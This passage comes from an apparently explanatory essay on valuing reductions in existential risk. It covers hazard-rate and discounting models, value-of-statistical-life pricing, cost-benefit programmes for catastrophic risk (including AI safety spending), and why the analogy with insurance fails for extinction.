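In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds this to the model. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good, and let S be the expected value of the safe period. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

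f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than f × v. The second part is the risk reduction, f × r, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period. If the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period, removing a tenth of this century's risk has the following value, in centuries.

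| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing extinction risk now is large only if the danger is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend a lot on getting through the weekend. If the same danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and might do better to enjoy themselves.

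If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a billion a year, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 100,000 centuries. The date of the Earth's end would again affect this estimate, because humanity would have a good chance of surviving until then.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how greater wisdom would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Ord hopes, for example, that humanity will become more united. Thorstad points out that several countries each have at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do.

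Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural causes make up a tiny part of the total risk this century, which Ord puts at one in six. A group able to spread a deadly disease across the Earth might well be able to send it to Mars.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk may rise for centuries but then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the dangers people fear most come from new technology. He adds that the result requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a newer model by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner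 (2026) in which technology can raise the risk directly but also provides more ways to protect against it. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but societies may still not spend the right amount.

Thorstad also does not address the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence might manage all the other risks, because he thinks it needs a longer treatment. Many people who expect the period of danger to be short rely on that possibility, so his case against them is incomplete.

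### If nobody knows the risk

People may also be unsure how high the hazard rate is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it is one in a thousand a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected loss of future value from extinction now is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

Using the average hazard rate instead would give only about 1,010 years. Most of the value comes from the unlikely case where the risk is low, because humanity then lasts much longer.

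This doesn't by itself justify the large estimates of what prevention is worth. In the model with a constant risk, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v whatever the risk is, so the average is also f × v for someone who is unsure about the risk. The possible worlds with a long future don't raise that average, because in those worlds there is very little risk to remove now.

Uncertainty matters much more if the risk may be high now and low later. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20% a century, and a 1% chance to a danger that lasts two centuries and is followed by a risk of 0.01% a century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

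0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160 ≈ 1.7 centuries

which is 17 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. If the later risk in the second case is one in a billion a year, the average is about 1,000 centuries. To keep the value near one-tenth of a century, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, and his arguments show only that nobody has given good reasons to expect it. A 1% chance is also far from the minuscule probabilities that make people suspicious of fanaticism.

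### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value into 20 scenarios. The risk may stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, rise again for a second dangerous period, or decline gradually towards a floor. The value of each year may stay constant, grow linearly, grow with the square or cube of time, or grow fast and then level off. The paper measures time in years and varies how long the protection lasts.

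In one worked example, the yearly risk of extinction is about 0.22% for a century, or one in five over the whole century, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of present value, even though the example stops after 10,000 years.

All 20 scenarios give a finite value, even if the universe lasts for ever. Each year's expected contribution is the previous year's multiplied by the growth factor for value and by the chance of surviving the year. When value grows with a power of time, its yearly growth rate falls towards zero. If the yearly risk of extinction stays at or above some fixed level above zero, it eventually outweighs the growth, and the contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

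But the value of reducing extinction risk varies enormously between scenarios. Suppose an action removes 0.01% of the risk for five years. If risk and value stay constant, the action is worth about four hours of the present world. If there is only one dangerous period and value grows cubically, it is worth about 55,000 years. Even though every value is finite, a scenario with a minuscule probability can therefore outweigh the others. A one-in-a-million chance of the most valuable scenario adds about 20 days, more than a hundred times the value of the least valuable one. *How bad would human extinction be?*, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities summarises the work, is mistaken to infer from the finite values that this can't happen.

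How long the protection lasts also matters. With constant risk and value, protection for 50 years is worth about 47 times as much as protection for one year, but extending it from 500 to 2,000 years increases its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce the risk for more than 50 years, since laws change and other people might have taken the same precautions later anyway.

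He notes that his proof fails if the risk falls to zero, or if value grows exponentially without limit. The expected loss can also be infinite when the risk has a floor but nobody knows how low it is. Suppose the yearly hazard rate h is constant and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. Without a final date, the loss is v/h, which is finite for every rate above zero. But the average of v/h over that range is infinite, because rates very close to zero give such enormous losses.

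A final date removes this infinity and leaves a surprisingly small average loss. If humanity can last at most a billion years, the average loss is about 1,670 years of value. If people keep the Earth habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years, as in Harry's plan, it rises only to about 3,270. The average would be much larger if people thought there was a real chance of near-perfect safety. For example, a 1% chance of no risk at all for a billion years would make it at least 10 million years.

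### Discounting

The discount rate, d, affects L the same way as the hazard rate, h, but the reasons for using it are different. Economists discount future income partly because people expect to be richer later. They may also apply pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. And they may discount for the chance of extinction, which h already includes.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, discounted the future by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction and rejected any pure time preference beyond that. This rate implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity will end within a century, and it puts the loss from extinction at 1,000 years' value. Adding a separate hazard rate for the same dangers would count them twice.

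A pure time preference of 3% a year would reduce the loss to about 33 years' value, even if humanity were certain to last a billion years. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh accepts rates of 3 to 5% for comparing incomes but not for comparing lives. At 5% a year, one life today counts as much as

1.05⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 billion

lives in 500 years. By the same reasoning, Christopher Columbus's life was worth more than the lives of everyone alive now. At 0.1%, one life today counts as much as only 1.6 lives in 500 years.

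Many philosophers reject pure time preference because they can't see why the date of a benefit should affect how much it matters. Others defend it by saying that people may care more about those close to them, such as their children, than about remote descendants. This supports giving the next few generations less weight than one's own, but it only weakly supports lowering the weight at the same rate for ever, since people have no closer tie to descendants in 1,000 years than to those in 1,100.

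In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that people who want to give the far future little weight may not need pure time preference. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, a hazard rate of about 0.22% a year, the loss from extinction is about 450 years' value without any other discounting. But this works only if the risk stays that high, whereas pure time preference at 3% keeps the loss small even if the risk falls to almost nothing.

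### Whether more danger means less prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. In their model, everyone faces a yearly risk of dying individually, m, and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction, M. A selfish person discounts the future at about m + M, because either event would stop them enjoying it. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it only at M if births replace deaths, because their family would then survive individual deaths but not extinction.

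For example, suppose m is 1.25% and M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.35% to 2.35%, and the value they place on the future falls from about 74 years to 43. The other person's rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the value falls from 1,000 years to about 91. The proportional loss is larger for the person who cares most about later generations.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that warning people about extinction may backfire by making them impatient, and they offer this as one explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing it. But they also say that governments mostly behave as though the risk were zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient. This effect may become important if people start to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't explain much of the present neglect.

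They allow one exception. People who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception covers much of what matters here, since nobody should pay for a measure they don't expect to reduce the risk. In Ord's model, a measure that removes a given share of this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. A greater danger lowers the value of a defence that will take centuries to build, or of one that cuts the risk by the same share for ever, because humanity is less likely to survive to benefit. But when the danger is single and immediate, removing it is worth much more if the danger is greater.

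## The view that extinction should be priced like other fatal risks

The loss from extinction can be anything from the value of a few decades of human existence to that of many millions of years, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last. One way to avoid disputes about that length is to count only the people now alive. Governments already put a price on small cuts in a person's risk of dying in a car crash. On this view, they should use the same price for the risk of dying in a pandemic that kills everyone, since either one kills the person. The deaths of present people would then be enough to justify spending far more on preventing extinction than governments do now.

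### How economists measure the value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to find out what people will pay for safety. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, often for a cut in their risk of death of around 1 in 10,000 a year. Or they can look at how much people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra employers have to pay workers who service nuclear reactors. European agencies tend to rely on surveys and American ones on wages.

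For example, if a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical safe job, the implied value of a life is $10 million. This is the price of a small risk spread over many people, not a sum anyone has offered for a particular worker's life.

Both methods have weaknesses. People who answer a survey don't have to pay what they say they would, and they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Workers in dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most people do, or may not know how dangerous their jobs are. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million but allowed for a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

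The value of preventing a death can also depend on how the person would die. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They think the same should apply to starving in a nuclear winter or dying of an engineered disease.

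In medicine, analysts usually price years of healthy life instead of whole lives. American researchers often use $50,000 a year, a figure that dates from the mid-1990s. Shulman and Thornley say that this figure has no particular moral basis, and that adjusting it for inflation and economic growth since then would raise it to more than $100,000.

### Why the price does not carry over to large risks

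Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because hardly anyone has $10 million. Even at much smaller sums, each further dollar is harder to give up than the last.

The formula Weitzman's model gave for a whole society also works for one person. Suppose an American consumes $56,000 a year, values their life at $10 million when risks are small, and has to pay out of a single year's consumption. If their risk aversion, η, is 2, the most they would pay is as follows.

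| Risk of death removed | $10 million × risk | Most they would pay | Value of a life this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $980 | $9.8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $53,000 | $530,000 |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 | $55,700 |

People could pay more to avoid a fatal risk if they spread the cost over several years, but the implied value of their lives would still fall as the risk grew. It would fall because they have less money left to give up, not because their lives are worth less to them.

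The loss of $8 × 10¹⁶ in the earlier worked example is therefore a rate for converting reductions in risk into dollars. It equals about 800 years of the world's output, so nobody could pay it. The rate gives a sensible value when a premium lowers everyone's risk by one in a million, but too high a value when the reduction is 1% or more. For reductions that large, economists need a model in which losing each further dollar hurts people more as they get poorer.

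The price also comes from risks that leave nearly everyone else alive. A worker who accepts a higher wage for dangerous work expects their children and their town to survive an accident, so the wage doesn't show what they would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once.

### Posner's price for humanity

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He focused on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress before they became a real threat.

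Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative. That is $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive, far below the value American agencies used for a single life. He assumed the collider at Brookhaven had a one in 10 million chance of causing disaster each year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year. He could then compare that loss with the value of the physicists' discoveries, as he would any other cost.

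The assumed probability matters far more here than the price of a life. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, lists the upper bounds that the two groups of physicists put on the yearly risk. The table converts those bounds into money, first using Posner's price and then using the loss from the worked example.

| Upper bound on the yearly risk | Expected loss at $600 trillion | Expected loss at $8 × 10¹⁶ |
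|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven group, most favourable case) | $1,200 | $160,000 |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN group) | $1.2 million | $160 million |
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven group, main case) | $1.2 billion | $160 billion |
| 1 in 50,000 (Brookhaven group, least favourable case) | $12 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The second price is about 130 times the first, but the highest bound is ten million times the lowest, so someone deciding whether to run the collider would learn more from better physics than from a better estimate of the value of life.

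Parson agrees with Posner that all four risks deserve more attention and effort. But he finds that Posner develops his framework "thinly" and applies it "unevenly", and that the persuasive parts of the book rest on separate arguments for each risk. On climate change, for example, Posner thought gradual warming was too small a problem to justify the cost of stopping it, and worried instead about sudden changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or runaway heating. Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, but Posner didn't estimate one for these changes, and nobody else had done so in a risk assessment.

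The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can track them and count old craters. Parson reports that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, big enough to kill most or all people, strikes every 50 to 100 million years. With 6.5 billion people alive when he was writing, that is 65 to 130 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, preventing them would be worth $650 million to $1.3 billion a year, close to the billion dollars that Rees suggested. Parson puts expected deaths from impacts of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, so most of the benefit of asteroid defence would come from preventing impacts that humanity would survive.

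In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson considered the same kind of sum for a later and more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. He wanted to know what a court should do if asked to stop the collider. In one calculation, he multiplied the value of a year of life by the number of people and the number of years the Earth has left. At $100,000 a year, with 8 billion people and a billion years, the loss is $8 × 10²³.

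At that price, even the CERN group's bound on the risk from the Brookhaven collider allows an expected loss of $1,600 trillion a year, about 16 times what the world produces. At Posner's price, the same bound allows an expected loss of $1.2 million a year. A judge who used the larger figure would stop almost any experiment whose risk physicists couldn't bound more tightly, while one who used the smaller figure would let most go ahead. Johnson's sum starts from an ordinary price for a year of life, but it counts all the future people whom this view was supposed to leave out. It also assumes that, without the accident, humanity would last as long as the Earth.

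### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley include only people whom governments already count. The benefits of their ten-year programme, which passed the test earlier, cover only American lives. They estimate that about 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth about $517 billion, still more than their $400 billion limit on its cost.

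They take most of their probabilities from Ord. Over the next century, he gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

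All three probabilities are open to question. Shulman and Thornley assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman expects less famine than the estimate they cite. On the other hand, Ord's 3% excludes pandemics that would kill billions but allow humanity to recover. Neither point changes the total much. Leaving nuclear war out lowers the risk per decade only from 1.85% to 1.35%.

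A bigger uncertainty is how far the programme would reduce the risk. Their cautious estimate is 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the decade's risk, but they think 0.5 points, more than a quarter of the risk, is more likely. With the higher figure, the government's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. However, it would be remarkable if one country could remove a quarter of the world's risk for $40 billion a year.

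The medical price leaves a smaller margin. At $100,000 for a year of life, the programme is worth about $412 billion on the cautious estimate, barely more than the $400 billion limit on its cost. At $50,000 it is worth $206 billion, and it would have to lower the risk by almost 0.2 points to justify spending $400 billion.

Shulman and Thornley reply that their probabilities don't need to be accurate, only above some low value. At their cautious prices, a $400 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points. If the whole risk were 30 times lower than they think, the programme would have to remove all of it to break even.

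They give a better answer in a footnote about pandemics. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion would go on biological threats. It would pay for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in waterways and sewage. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth

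0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

which is slightly more than the biological measures would cost. People can therefore support more than nine-tenths of the spending without any estimate of the risk of extinction, as long as they think it would prevent one ordinary pandemic in five. Shulman and Thornley expect that to be easy, though they don't show it.

The remaining $20 billion would be split equally between preventing nuclear war and making artificial intelligence safe. At the cautious prices, this spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 in 100,000. That seems a modest reduction if the risk is anywhere near 1.85%, though the money would still have to achieve it. Artificial intelligence would receive only about 3% of the budget even though it accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, so the most useful change to the programme might be to divide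 the budget differently rather than to change its size.

The full $400 billion would cost each American about $120 a year. Other governments might share the bill, since the programme would protect their citizens too. Shulman and Thornley point out that an extra $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by only 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

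### Jones on spending during a dangerous decade

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on prevention if artificial intelligence might soon kill everyone, instead of starting from a list of projects. He compares this with the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of their national income in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

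In his main case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove half of the removable part. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and people not yet born are given no weight. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The lower figure mentioned earlier, 8.1%, is the average of 10 million runs with randomly drawn inputs. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending in the main case rises to 29.5%.

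These results are hard to square with the value Jones puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years uses up about 1.6 years' income. It buys a reduction in risk of a third of a percentage point. After allowing for discounting and for the ten years people will already have lived, the model values a life at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth

0.0033 × 120 ≈ 0.4 years' income

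or a quarter of what it costs. The reason seems to be that the equation, in the version of March 2025, includes ten years' spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year's sacrifice when it calculates the cost. If the sacrifice counts in all ten years, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Spending 15.8% a year would then be right only if the initial risk were 10%. The average of 8.1% comes from the same equation, so it is probably much too high as well.

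The book-chapter version of the paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the cases considered. A simpler calculation shows how much that spending would have to reduce the risk. US national income is about $85,000 a person, so 1% of it for 20 years is $17,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, then to break even the spending has to lower each person's risk of death by 0.17 percentage points, which is about a sixth of a 1% risk.

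Nobody knows how much of the risk spending would remove. The random runs treat every share from none to all as equally likely, and Jones has no data to narrow the range. He acknowledges that much depends on this. Even in his original model, the best level of spending falls to zero if the money is a fifth as effective as in the main case, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

### Growiec and Prettner on paying for a safe future

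*The Economics of p(doom)* gives still larger figures, because the future at stake is much richer. Growiec and Prettner imagine that artificial intelligence takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match people's, consumption grows by up to 40% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies. They calculate the largest share of consumption worth giving up, every year forever, to be certain of the good outcome. They count the whole future, discounted at 0.2% to 5% a year, so their estimates cover more than the people alive today.

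For these calculations they assume that doubling consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are (η = 1). The results below are for growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%.

| Risk removed | Most worth paying, as a share of each year's consumption |
|---|---|
| 1% at the takeover, then 1% fifty years later | 25% |
| 10% at the takeover | 87.5% |
| 10% at the takeover, then 10% fifty years later | 93.9% |

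For the lowest risks, they conclude that people should pay "at least 10% of consumption each year". The exact figure is about 12%, the lowest across all their growth and discount rates. They connect this conclusion with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction from artificial intelligence below 0.01%. But his estimate allows for the possibility that AI never takes over, while the calculation assumes that it already has. The 10% payment would therefore remove a risk of about 2%, roughly 200 times his estimate.

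Giving up 93.9% of consumption would also be less bad in this model than it sounds. If consumption grows by 30% a year, people who give up that much return to their present standard of living after about nine years, and then become richer than ever. With growth of 5%, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 10% risk at the takeover falls from 87.5% to 71%.

The results also implicitly assume that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. If they consume only 100 times that level, removing the 10% risk is worth about 77% of consumption with 30% growth and about 47% with 5% growth.

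The answer depends most on η. With an η of 1, Growiec and Prettner find that a society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. With an η of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, it should accept no more than 0.28%, because extra wealth then adds so little to well-being that almost no amount of it is worth risking everyone's life for. They use an η of 1 to calculate payments because at higher values people would give up nearly everything or refuse to build the technology at all, so their percentages are cautious in that sense.

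Proponents of this view conclude that society spends far too little on making artificial intelligence safe, since many experts put the danger above 10% and the spending is close to zero as a share of income. But the shares of income they calculate are for a payment that removes the whole risk, and the model does not show whether anyone can buy that much safety at any price.

All these sums are finite, but most are far from negligible. Shulman and Thornley's $120 a year is small for most Americans, but 10% of consumption is not, so people who recommend paying that much can't defend it by saying that it would hardly be noticed.

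### The people these sums leave out

Someone who accepts the total view will object that Shulman and Thornley ignore nearly everything that extinction would destroy. The two don't deny that future generations matter, but they think governments should set budgets without appealing to them, because that appeal would justify taxes and cuts that voters would never accept. They also claim that this would do the future very little harm, because a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as one that gave future generations overwhelming importance.

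One reason is that both governments would start with the same projects. Early detection of new diseases and research on making artificial intelligence safe save present lives cheaply, and they also do the most to prevent extinction. Another is that one project can reduce the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would lower it by only another 0.25.

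The example shows why later spending achieves less, but not that the remaining risk is small. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the risk that each policy would leave. Even a difference small enough to be covered by the word "almost" could matter a great deal. If the more ambitious government lowered the risk by a further hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 expected lives counting only people now alive, and a trillion if extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. People who accept the larger number have good reason to want the extra spending.

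The two policies differ most over refuges, where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens will pay to act on their moral beliefs, as American agencies have sometimes done. The Justice Department, for example, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would give $5 a year for the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

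Some surveys suggest that people might be willing to pay a tax to reduce the risk of extinction. In one, 23% of people agreed with Parfit that extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left a few survivors. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People who agree with a statement may still be unwilling to pay a tax, but these answers suggest that many people who ignore future generations have not thought about them.

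Shulman and Thornley would let those who care most about the future try to persuade everyone else, and have governments spend more as citizens become willing to pay. They also want these advocates to promise not to push governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise, voters may fear that the advocates would use public money to impose heavy burdens on the present generation, and may refuse to support even projects that would benefit everyone.

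## Whether the comparison with insurance holds

Calling the payment a premium suggests that people should pay it for the same reason they insure their houses. Homeowners usually pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because insurers have to cover their own costs. If the same reasoning applied to extinction, people should be willing to pay more than the expected benefit, Δp × L.

### Why householders pay more than the expected loss

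Suppose a family owns $500,000, including a house worth $300,000, and there is a 0.2% chance that a fire will destroy the house this year. The expected loss is $600. To find the most the family should pay for full cover, x, economists need a rule for how well-being depends on wealth. A common choice is logarithmic utility, the case in which η is 1. The family is then indifferent between buying cover and going without when

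ln(500,000 − x) = 0.998 × ln(500,000) + 0.002 × ln(200,000)

which makes x about $915, half as much again as the expected loss.

The family will pay this much because money is worth more to the poor than to the rich. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar does two and a half times as much good for a family with $200,000 as for one with $500,000. With insurance, the family gives up money while it is rich and receives money if a fire makes it poor.

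An insurer can offer this because it covers many houses. If it covers a million of them and the fires are independent, it will pay for about 2,000 fires a year, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 5%. It can charge $750, keep $150 for its costs and profit, and still leave every family better off. On average, the other $600 goes back to families whose houses burned down, so householders as a group give up much less than they pay.

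### Nobody is left to collect

Extinction leaves nobody to receive a payout. Even life insurance, which pays after the buyer has died, needs a surviving family.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) credits the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker with distinguishing, in 1972, three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance pays out after the loss, self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. For a house, these might be a fire policy, a sprinkler and safer wiring. The paper applies self-insurance and self-protection to whole countries. A grain reserve, for example, reduces the harm from a failed harvest, while a treaty may reduce the chance of a war.

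Some measures are both self-insurance and self-protection, depending on which disaster is considered. A refuge in which a few people could survive a nuclear winter is self-insurance against nuclear war, because it reduces the loss if war occurs. It is also self-protection against extinction, because it makes extinction less likely.

The comparison with fire insurance makes self-protection look easier to justify than it is. Money spent on deflecting asteroids never produces a payout. The buyer also has to know how much the protection lowers the risk, whereas a family buying fire insurance from a reliable insurer does not need to know how much the policy lowers the risk of fire.

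Still, people can have strong reasons to protect something they have no reason to insure. Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with goods that have a market value. In 1977, the economists Cook and Graham pointed out that there was no similar theory for irreplaceable goods. Parents may see little point in a policy that pays them a fortune if their child dies, because the money would not bring the child back, but they may spend a great deal on keeping the child safe.

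### Why risk aversion may not favour protection

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on measures that make a loss smaller, but may even spend less on self-protection, meaning measures that make a loss less likely.

For the family above, safer wiring that halves the risk of fire from 0.2% to 0.1% has an expected benefit of $300. With logarithmic utility, risk aversion raises the most the family should pay for it to about $457. But suppose the house is in the path of a wildfire and has a 90% chance of burning down, which a firebreak would lower to 80%. The expected benefit is $30,000, and someone who cared only about average wealth would pay up to that much, but risk aversion lowers the most the family should pay to about $19,800.

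If the firebreak fails, as it probably will, the family will lose both the house and the money it spent on the firebreak. Self-protection leaves people poorer in the worst case, when they need money most, whereas insurance pays out in that case.

Extinction differs from both kinds of fire. Paying a premium can't leave the victims poorer afterwards, since they will all be dead. But the usual reason for paying more than the expected loss is that an extra dollar would do more good for a family the loss has impoverished. Extinction leaves no such family, so that reason doesn't apply either.

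Critics of the comparison add that lives, unlike dollars, do not lose value as their number grows. If the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first, nobody should pay extra to avoid losing many lives at once. Kent's appeal to risk aversion assumed instead that many deaths together may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

If outcomes are valued by expectation, a 0.1% chance of saving everyone alive is worth as much as saving 8 million lives for certain. So it doesn't follow, as some critics conclude, that people should prefer saving one life for certain to a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The critics' argument removes the reason for paying more than the expected benefit, but it doesn't reduce the expected benefit.

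### The highest acceptable premium

Extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, which limits how much they should give up, as in Weitzman's formula for an η of 2. Logarithmic utility gives a similar formula.

Suppose that extinction, if it happens, will happen at the end of this year. Let b be the value of surviving beyond then, measured in years of present consumption, so that the loss L is b times what people consume in a year. They can give up a share s of this year's consumption to lower the probability of extinction by Δp. With logarithmic utility, the sacrifice costs −ln(1 − s) and the expected benefit is bΔp. The payment is worthwhile if

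−ln(1 − s) < bΔp

so the highest acceptable premium, as a share of the year's consumption, is

s = 1 − e^(−bΔp)

If the premium removes all of the risk, Δp equals the original risk. The table gives the results for b = 200, close to the 180 years at which Jones values a life, and for two larger values of b.

| Value of survival, b | Risk falls by 1 percentage point | By 0.1 points | By 0.001 points | By one in a billion |
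|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 86% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 years | almost 100% | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.1% |

A finite loss justifies almost as much spending as an infinite one when the reduction in risk, Δp, is much larger than 1/b, where b is the value of survival in years of consumption. If survival is worth a million years of consumption, lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points justifies giving up all but 0.005% of a year's consumption. An infinite loss would justify giving up that last 0.005% as well, which makes little practical difference.

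When Δp is much smaller than 1/b, the loss can be treated as an ordinary one. The highest acceptable share is then almost exactly bΔp, which is the basic test, C < Δp × L, expressed in years of consumption. If b is 200, this approximation stops working when Δp reaches around half a percentage point. Someone with a fixed view of what extinction would cost should therefore accept enormous sacrifices for a measure with a large Δp, but refuse all but a tiny payment for one with a small Δp.

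If b is infinite, e^(−bΔp) is zero for every Δp above zero, so people should give up everything for any reduction at all.

The largest percentages are unrealistic, because people who gave up 99.995% of their consumption would starve. If they need a tenth of what they now consume to stay alive, they can't pay more than 90%. They should be willing to pay that much once bΔp reaches 2.3, and a larger loss can't raise the payment.

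People can pay more in total if they can spread the cost over time. If b is 200, removing a 1% risk justifies giving up 86% of one year's consumption. If the danger is ten years away, and later benefits count as much as present ones, removing the risk justifies giving up 18% a year for ten years, or 1.8 years' consumption. The total cannot exceed bΔp, which here is two years' consumption. This is why Jones can value avoiding a 1% risk at more than a year's output per head.

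### Risk aversion and the size of the premium

The formula also shows how extinction differs from a house fire as people become more averse to risk. The next table uses the same family, with b = 200. When η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

| η | Most the family should pay for fire insurance | Most worth paying to remove a 0.1% risk of extinction | To remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
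| 0 | $600 | 20% of a year's consumption | everything |
| 1 | $915 | 18% | 86% |
| 2 | about $1,500 | 17% | 67% |
| 3 | about $2,600 | 15% | 55% |

Greater risk aversion makes the family pay more for insurance but makes people pay less to prevent extinction. Insurance protects the family against poverty, whereas paying to prevent extinction makes people poorer, and the more they mind being poor, the less they should pay. However risk-averse they are, they should never pay more than the expected benefit, so the usual argument for paying an insurer more than the expected loss doesn't apply to preventing extinction.

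This comparison uses the same value of survival, b, in every row, but b may also depend on η. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) finds, as Growiec and Prettner did, that more risk-averse people should accept a smaller risk of extinction from artificial intelligence in return for faster economic growth. The largest risk they should accept is 33% with logarithmic utility, and 2% or less with an η of 2 or 3. Jones notes that extra consumption adds little for people who already have plenty.

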